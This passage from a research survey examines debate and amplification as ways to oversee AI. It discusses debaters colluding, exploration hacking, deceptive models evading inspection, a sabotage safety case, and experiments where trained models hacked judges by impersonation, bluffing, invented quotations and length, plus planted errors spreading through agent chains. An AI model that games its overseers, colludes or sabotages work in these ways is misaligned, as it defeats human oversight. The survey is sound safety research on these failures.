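The zero-sum reward discourages this, because Bob wins by exposing her and she can't offer him part of her reward to keep quiet. In many other games, players who meet repeatedly can cooperate by returning favours, but Irving and colleagues point out that repetition doesn't change the best strategy in a zero-sum game, since a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately.

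That argument assumes that the debaters care only about the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 to each debater, but getting the judge to accept a particular false answer is worth 10 to both. Bob gains 1 by exposing Alice but gives up 10. The rewards still add up to a fixed total, but the debaters share an interest that the rewards don't measure.

Training should reduce this cooperation, because Bob gets more reward whenever he speaks up. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes does. If Bob speaks up once in 1,000 debates, a million debates will contain about 1,000 examples. If he speaks up once in a billion, the chance of even one example in a million debates is 0.1%. When a model avoids a well-rewarded behaviour so that training can't reinforce it, researchers call this exploration hacking.

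Imitation gives a model less opportunity to resist its training. The trainers supply the overseer's answer to every training question, so the model can't avoid being taught an answer by never producing it. But it could behave well throughout training and differently afterwards.

The copies may not need to exchange messages to cooperate. Two copies of one model in similar situations tend to reason the same way, so each can guess what the other will do. Both might decide never to mention who funded a study, and the judge would see nothing unusual in the transcript.

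AI agents have already helped one another cheat. The OpenAI agents that Anderson described in 2026 shared exploits through a hidden message board. But nothing in that account suggests that they stood to gain by exposing each other, so we can't tell from the incident whether a zero-sum reward would have stopped them.

Irving and colleagues suggested letting the debaters read each other's activations so that deliberate lies would be harder to hide. Hubinger considers a form of debate in which each debater can inspect earlier copies of the other and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous reasoning. The obvious way to teach debaters to recognize such reasoning is with examples of deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create. In this version, the second debater also has to defend the second most likely answer, so it argues for something it doesn't believe. Any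 test for deception has to allow this assigned advocacy and still catch dangerous deception.

Access to activations also doesn't give Bob a motive to expose deception. In a forum discussion about debate, one critic said that it may make debaters able to expose deception, but that the hard part is getting them to do so reliably. The critic called avoiding cooperation between debaters "essentially the entire problem". Another participant thought the problem was plausibly solvable, and wanted a method to last only until AI systems could help align their successors. The critic replied that nobody has a principled argument for how far debate can go before it becomes dangerous. If both debaters share a hidden aim, reading each other's activations might help them coordinate in a way the judge can't follow.

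### What has to go right in training

Hubinger distinguishes whether the training objective is good from whether training produces a model that pursues it. Even if HCH would be trustworthy, a model trained to imitate it might have other aims and imitate it only while doing so serves those aims.

Developers could have the amplified overseer inspect the model at intervals for signs of deception, but by the time it looks, the model may already be deceptive and have learned to hide it. Penalising signs of deception throughout training might stop deception from developing, but might also teach the model to pass inspections. Approval training could make both approaches harder because it directly rewards a model for fooling the overseer, which may encourage the model to hide facts or disguise its internal workings. But approval training might also produce assistants that give the overseer more help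 during inspections.

Because deception is hard to detect directly, Hubinger suggests checking for myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the consequences, so it has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later goal. Training on approval can also be compatible with myopia, since each answer gets its own rating. A debater has to plan several moves ahead, so developers could at most require it to ignore everything beyond the current debate, which may be difficult to enforce.

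*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lays out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It imagines an AI company that uses a model to do AI research and worries that the model will sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The model works in an offline data centre for 12 hours at a time, which replaces one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. Debate training continues throughout, and the company has to defend four claims:

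1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Exploration hacking threatens the first claim, so the sketch requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get one. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But if Bob is holding back, the test works only if the extra training gets him to try what he has been avoiding. Another idea is to have a model that developers trust make many attempts, then use the best ones to estimate how much reward a debater should be able to find. Developers wouldn't need to define scheming, only to detect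 missing reward. But the reward must favour honesty, or more exploration may just lead to better manipulation.

The judge can also be a problem, because the sketch uses a model to simulate human judges, and that model might misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Developers could test whether the judge model is capable of this, but the results may not be convincing for very capable models.

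Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. The company accepts the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of catching a false claim, ten debates would all miss it about one time in 1,000. But if the copies of the model cooperate, all ten could let it through. Debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims could also miss a paper that is accurate but subtly misleading. The company therefore also holds debates about the model's individual actions, though according to the sketch, it may need other methods too.

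For the fourth claim, the developer estimates how many bad actions sabotage would take and how many the model could get away with. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions in a run, and the model performs 1,000 actions per run, of which 0.1% are bad. That averages one bad action per run, and if bad actions occur independently, only about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But a model could sabotage one run in five at random, with five bad actions each time, and behave perfectly in the rest. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but 20% of its papers could be false. Resetting the data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the model doesn't have to remember anything between runs.

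## What have experiments shown about misleading arguments in debate?

The safety case for debate depends on well-trained debaters rarely giving wrong answers. No experiment has tested that claim as a whole. The experiments so far have measured three different things, which are easy to confuse.

| Finding | What researchers compare | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is more accurate | Verdicts with a debate and without one | Whether a debater would earn more by lying |
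| Honest debaters have an advantage | How a debater does when arguing for the right answer and for a wrong one | Whether training would find a lie that works |
| The judge resists exploitation | Verdicts before and after debaters train to win that judge over | Whether the judge would resist a stronger debater |

### Consultancy and the agent score difference

Most studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge may ask the consultant questions before deciding. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on several of these studies, describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF.

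Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that consultancy is a poor baseline. If judges do better in debate, that may only be because they hear both sides, whereas in consultancy they hear only one, which is wrong half the time. A judge who gets no help is also a poor baseline if the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't, because the debate then supplies missing information as well as arguments.

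They also object to using the judge's accuracy as a measure. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side, it argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever the model said would therefore be right just as often without overseeing anything, and would still believe the model if it began to lie.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI does by telling the truth. The AI argues for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in another. Let p₁ be the judge's belief in the true answer after the first run, and p₀ the judge's belief in the false answer after the other. Then

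agent score difference = log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a liar with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Telling the truth earns a slightly higher reward here, but the judge still thinks the liar's answer is probably right. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

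Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. They reported a version based on squared errors, which equals twice the gap between the two beliefs.

| Method | Agent score difference | Gap between the two beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
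| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate looks far better than consultancy, but only a little better than having the judge decide alone. Consultancy also did much worse than a single argument with no questions, so talking with one persuader seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. The trial was small, and the agents lied because they were prompted to. A model that had learned to lie through training might be better at it.

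### Early studies with hidden stories

In 2022, experiments with short debates between people failed to make judges more accurate at answering questions about a story they hadn't read. The following year, Michael and colleagues got a better result with stories from the same collection. Their human debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotes. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the 2023 team attributed their better result partly to longer debates, which ended only when the judge chose to end them. Debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

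In 2024, Khan and colleagues used newer language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as supporters of debate had hoped.

Later work showed that much of this depended on hiding the story from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone. Giving the judge the text worked better still. When nobody had extra information, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 became slightly more accurate as a judge, Gemini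 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the smallest model did worse than it did alone.

To measure the advantage for honesty separately, researchers in the same study gave each debater two Elo ratings (the measure of playing strength used in chess), one for arguing the right side and one for arguing the wrong side. All five debaters did better on the right side. But on questions without a hidden text, the advantage didn't clearly grow as debaters got more persuasive, so the encouraging trend Khan and colleagues found may not hold outside reading comprehension.

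Kenton and colleagues also examined what happens when the AI picks its own answer. In consultancy, the judge usually accepted the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the AI, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. If trainers used these verdicts as rewards, debate would therefore be less likely than consultancy to reinforce a model's mistakes, but the researchers did not train any models in this study.

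### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the same problem as the debaters. The experiments used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model acted as critic. Unlike Bob in a zero-sum debate, the critic could agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

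For comparison, the proposer also defended its own solution without a critic, a setup called open consultancy. This addresses part of the complaint about weak baselines, because the proposer never has to argue for a solution it would not have chosen. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly.

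| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
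| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. This pattern is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

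Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped the judge only when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't benefit. With only five pairs, the study can't show which condition matters more, or whether both simply result from using more capable models.

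Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each outcome. One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposed program only checked that s was at least n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and pointed out that for n = 3 and s = 3, the program would go ahead even though the sum must be at least 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

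In the other example, a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0, but no such rule existed. It then confidently dismissed the critic's correct objection, so the debate failed even though the judge had been told about the error.

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the benefit. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because it improved the judge's performance without a critic.

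This study measured the judge's accuracy. The debaters had not trained to win, and the critics had little reason to mislead anyone. When critics were wrong, they had mostly accepted bad solutions and seldom invented objections to good ones.

### A judge who can check a few facts

In April 2026 an independent researcher tested whether a judge is harder to mislead when it can check some of the facts. The experiment used descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The debaters had the descriptions and the judge didn't, but in some runs the judge could ask another model whether particular claims matched them.

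| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The figures are the share of debates that the dishonest side won. One check raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 28 out of 318.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had picked an essentially true claim by the honest debater to check, and the fact-checker had rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed". Errors like this are mostly the fact-checker's fault. In about 80% of the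 smaller judge's cases, the judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. On the drug question, a dishonest debater could invite the judge to confirm that study 41 assigned patients at random, and not mention that its researchers switched the outcome measure.

These lies can't have been very convincing, though, because the larger judge chose the honest side 98% of the time with no checks and no knowledge of the fictional worlds. Something in the arguments themselves must have given the liar away. Checks could raise the judge's accuracy by only about two percentage points, but could lower it by much more. If the liar were more skilled, checks might have more room to help than to hurt. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, too few to rule out an error rate of about 7%.

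### Rhetorical tricks and human judges

Liu and colleagues published a study of detective-story debates in October 2026. Rhetorical tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The meaning of this result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the debates.

The researchers started with four stories, each with a known culprit and an innocent suspect. For each one, they had a language model write one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones. In a manipulated debate, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or anchoring (getting the reader attached to an early piece of information). Six AI models then judged every manipulated debate alongside the plain version. A manipulated debate passed if at least one model switched to the side using these tactics and none switched away from it. If it failed,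 the researchers generated another and tested it.

So the 8.6-point figure covers only tricks that had already worked on a machine. If one attempt in 20 passed such a screen, the typical trick might have no effect on people, and the figure would still be the same. The result shows that people can fall for these tricks, but not how often they make a debate go wrong.

However, training also selects for successful tricks. Practising on a model of human verdicts screens tricks in the same way but much more thoroughly, so 8.6 points may underestimate what a trained debater could achieve.

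To make a manipulated debate, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain version. The opponent therefore had no chance to point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon, so the experiment shows only how well these tricks work when nobody answers them.

It is unclear whether a warning would have helped, but one result suggests it might. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This doesn't prove that noticing the manipulation protected them, because they were asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and people who had rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

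The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a much larger gap than the estimate for any trick. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could simply mean that the stories where it went first were easier.

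### Selecting the arguments that win

None of the 2026 experiments described so far rewarded a debater for fooling the judge. Two earlier projects did train debaters, using questions about stories hidden from the judge. Anthropic trained Claude for one-turn debates in 2023, and Arnesen and colleagues trained models for longer debates in 2024 and found that judges became more accurate. But the trainers in both projects assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they couldn't see whether a model that chooses its own answers would learn to choose better ones.

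That matters more than the judge's accuracy if the trained model will later answer questions without a debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured it in 2026 without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then scored each solution with each of its critiques. Picking the highest-scoring solution out of 10 or 20, a technique called best-of-N, roughly imitates training a model to score well with the judge.

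Without a critic, choosing the programming solutions that the judge liked best made the solver win more often, even though its solutions were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect on programming and reduced it on formal proofs. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped further with programming and grid puzzles but worsened results on proofs. Using the critic's most damaging critique out of ten instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference.

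The test covered only 28 questions. Best-of-N can also only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often, while real training can make a rare trick common.

That seems to have happened in another 2026 experiment. Researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to play both solver and critic on competition maths problems, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters as judge. The solutions improved and ended up more accurate than those of a model trained by consultancy. But the verdicts got worse, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

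So training can improve a model's answers while the judge becomes less reliable. The solver still had some incentive to answer correctly, since a correct solution was presumably a little harder to discredit. The published results come from a single training run for each method, and the model already solved most of the problems before training.

### Training against a fixed judge

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used harder maths problems, on which neither the solver nor the judge was close to perfect. One Gemini model played both Alice and Bob. The judge was a smaller model that never changed, so Alice and Bob could keep looking for its weaknesses. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems.

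The researchers also trained Alice without an opponent, and trained her directly on the correct answers to see how well she could do.

| What Alice was rewarded for | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the judge, no opponent | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Convincing the judge despite Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Giving the correct answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

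Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two points, which closed 45% of the gap with training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness of the accuracy more important. When the correct answers aren't known, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

When Alice trained without her opponent, Bob, she learned to write comments that impersonated him or the judge. About 90% of her solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop the habit of impersonation, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

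Some of debate's steadiness may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high, and half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Alice reached a higher peak with Bob, stopped improving after about 40% of the training, and her performance did not collapse afterwards.

Tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A model rewarded for correct answers earned much more reward on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but the gap was small for a model rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few training problems vulnerable to a trick could therefore be enough to teach a model to use it everywhere.

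### What Bob learned

Bob exploited the judge too. In early runs he could write as much as he liked, and he soon won almost every debate with long critiques, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited him to between 50 and 150 words. They think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players in some such way. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

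Telling Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he received a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer, and by the end he rarely conceded, whichever prompt he had received. Some of his criticisms identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

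The same pressure could work against dishonesty. In a separate test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she learned to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same accuracy as before. An instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, so the result may not carry over to a model that has learned to mislead for its own reasons.

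When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to 50 words, its accuracy fell. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and writing in capitals, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although she used her reply partly to accuse Bob, also in capitals. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that later exchanges added nothing when the judge was competent enough to check the first objection.

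It fits less well with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic does as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may not be enough to expose a critic's weaknesses, while thousands of training steps give Alice time to find them.

The researchers also tested whether Bob could have done better by training him against fixed solutions, with rewards based on the correct answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Recognizing a correct solution was apparently easier than convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway for Bob to learn from.

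Neither this study nor the others tested whether a trained Alice would learn to build obfuscated arguments. Maths problems with a single final answer are poorly suited to testing this, because Bob and the judge can sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare results without finding the flaw. In pilot debates about maths, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could expose a real mistake even though the answer was correct.

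## What have experiments shown about errors in decomposed tasks?

Researchers have tested amplification much less than debate, and few tests of amplification included anyone trying to mislead the system. Recent studies of language-model agents are closer to testing resistance to manipulation, because researchers planted errors on purpose. But most of those agents work in chains or committees, not in trees of subquestions that help a person oversee AI.

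### The first amplification experiments

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained a small neural network on five puzzles with known answers. In one puzzle, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the network has to predict where an item ends up after a given number of moves, such as 40. A hand-written program served as the overseer. It queried the network for the item's position after 20 moves, then used that position as the starting point of a second query for another 20. For single moves, the program got the correct answer directly from the data.

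A second network learned to imitate the overseer from only tens of thousands of examples, whereas a network trained directly on the correct answers needed tens of millions. The main network learned to solve the puzzles almost as quickly as it would have from correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation.

In the puzzle with moves, one wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. If the network correctly answers 99% of questions about 20 moves, the program will correctly answer only about 98% of questions about 40 moves. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy dropped slightly from each level of difficulty to the next. The errors shrank with training, because the easiest answers came from the data and each level learned from a more accurate one below it. The errors might not shrink if someone kept supplying false answers, which nobody did in these experiments.

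One of the other puzzles, finding the shortest route through a network of points, included a check. The program asked for the next point on the route and tested whether a direct link led there. If none did, it returned a question mark instead of an answer. The check catches impossible steps, but it would miss a real link that leads to a long detour.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up realistic tasks.

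### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tested this with people in late 2018. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes how 103 programmers worked on maths problems from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. A single programmer would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. That averages only about seven turns per problem, so many of the problems got too few turns for a fair test.

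The longest chain had 41 people and still failed, probably because of a bug in a single line of code. The bug was accidental, but finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was difficult to do in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

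These players could read all the earlier work, but an overseer in amplification may see only the answers to subquestions, so a small mistake like this could be even harder to find.

### An honest expert and a malicious one

Ought (2018) also had people split questions into trees of subquestions, which grew very large. To save work, it used "oracles", participants with all the background information, to directly answer the subquestions that researchers would learn least from. Those branches therefore couldn't show what happens when a subanswer is wrong.

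Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a test that included manipulation. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then used the same procedure to decide which answer to each question was honest. Neither expert could invent quotations.

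Ought tested a method that combines amplification and debate, since the judge chooses the questions but two opposing experts supply the answers. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable, but gave no error rate. One tree of 42 subquestions involved 22 people and ran for more than two months without producing a final answer. Judges also made avoidable mistakes, which Ought hoped to reduce by voting. To get trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree to explore only one path, which made the procedure more like debate.

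*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a simpler experiment with film reviews. An expert who had read a review made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, then supported the claim with quotations or with subclaims that had their own quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. At least four people judged each step without seeing the other steps, and the system accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

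| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The system accepted few false claims, but it also rejected most of the true ones. The results depend heavily on how Ought combined the judges' ratings, and the researchers chose the settings in this table after seeing the data. With a more lenient setting, the system accepted nine of the 25 false claims supported by subclaims. The experiment didn't show that adding a level of subclaims helped.

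In eight of those nine cases, the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim that misled them was that a film was about high-school activists. In the genuine quotations used to support it, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning to insult immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, but the second expert could answer only with short quotations, and no single one was conclusive.

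Ought's staff wrote the claims and arguments, and may have been less skilled at deception than a trained model would be. Evans (2020) shared the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai commented that the results didn't seem very conclusive, and couldn't find any later update.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI ran the largest early test on a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, usually without having read the book.

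For the final test, people read 40 new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each level.

Some errors came from missing context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Raters compared higher-level summaries with the summaries one level below, not with the book, so a summary that repeated the proposal would have counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original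 might have reduced the build-up of errors.

Extra training on the original passages generally improved the summaries one level up, but training on the whole tree was no better than training on only its first part. The tree did help with oversight, because a person could trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the original text.

Nobody tried to mislead this system either. Each level usually shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so a false detail would often drop out by chance. An attacker would do better with a falsehood that seems important enough to keep, such as an invented marriage proposal.

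### When a model gets its own subquestions wrong

*H²R* (2026) measures how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered maths problems in three parts, with the first two meant to help with the third. Its accuracy on the third part was 33 percentage points lower when its earlier answers were wrong, and it was right only 23.8% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers treat the gap as direct evidence that errors spread, but a model that fails the first two parts of a hard problem would probably struggle with the third anyway.

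*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) reports "near-total error propagation" on 40 research tasks, but the scores are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.2% on the first step and 20.1% on the final answer, so it must sometimes have got at least part of the final answer right without giving the expected intermediate results. Also, when a model nearly always fails the first step, there are few successes to compare with the failures.

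Planting errors avoids the first problem, because researchers can run the same question with and without the error.

### Planting errors on purpose

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted false information in six kinds of multi-agent system, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The agents were copies of one of three Qwen models, and the questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. When the false information reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When it was in the input shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

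This fits the earlier argument that errors shared by every copy are much more dangerous than isolated ones. But Yu and colleagues planted the errors in what an agent read, and the agent could reject them before passing anything on, so the small drop doesn't show that the systems filtered out false subanswers. The systems also made many mistakes without planted errors. One answered only 38% of questions correctly under those conditions, and 8% after the researchers corrupted the shared input.

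An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), made some agents faulty by either rewriting their instructions or inserting errors in their messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat groups and 23.7 in chains. The researchers attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several agents' answers to the same subtask. In amplification, each copy usually answers a different subquestion, so the overseer would have to ask every question several times to get this protection. The faulty agents were also inconsistent saboteurs, since they gradually lost track of their instructions to make errors and corrected their work when other agents asked them to.

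In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined how errors spread with depth by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through chains of arithmetic steps with a fault planted in the first. On average, hidden faults corrupted 0.9 later steps in chains of three and 4.7 in chains of seven. Much of this growth is unavoidable, since each step uses the number from the step before. Asking Claude to try again didn't help, because the fault was still there.

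Chen and colleagues also tested whether Claude could find and repair hidden faults. When Claude received the correct result of the previous step, it recovered in 67% of cases. Without that result, it recovered in only 8%, no more often than when nobody had asked it to look for faults. So telling an overseer to look for errors may help little if the overseer can't check subanswers independently. Claude did much better when a tool failed openly. In the arithmetic task, it responded to every open failure by doing the calculation itself and getting the right answer.

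False statements can also become harder to detect as they pass through the stages of a task. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted falsehoods through four stages of processing. The researchers' detectors found 70.5% of them at every stage, but found about 23% at the first stage and not at the last. Later agents may have left these falsehoods out or reworded them so that they were harder to recognise, and only the rewording would help an attacker.

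### Built for capability or for oversight

Developers of recursive systems that aim for better performance mostly guard against accidental errors. One prompt for Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models instructs the main model to verify each answer before another call uses it. One way to do this is to ask again and accept the answer only if both calls agree, but that doesn't help if both make the same mistake. *Think, But Don't Overthink* reports that when such systems recursed more deeply, one model stopped searching the text it had been given and listed numbers from nuclear physics.

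*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues that recursion can also limit how far errors spread. Each subtask returns its answer and discards its reasoning, so mistakes in that reasoning can't directly affect other branches. This should also make it harder for a corrupted copy to spread persuasive arguments, but it leaves the overseer with less to examine if the answer looks suspicious.

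*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system for helping people check AI work. A model repeatedly splits a solution in two and looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part. The system pools all the reported errors. If the check of one part misses an error, the checks of larger or smaller parts can still report it. A corrupted check couldn't suppress those reports, but it could invent errors and waste the experts' limited time.

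### What a test of manipulation would need to measure

A direct test would replace one subanswer with a false one, keep everything else the same and record how often the overseer's conclusion changes. Researchers would also have to distinguish believing a false answer from mentioning it. An overseer who writes "one report says study 41 finds a benefit, but its own table shows none" has caught the error. In a travel-planning experiment in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), researchers told a booking agent to give the wrong destination, and the automatic scoring model penalised other agents for reporting the mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a false claim only when an agent repeats it or relies on it, not when the agent rejects it.

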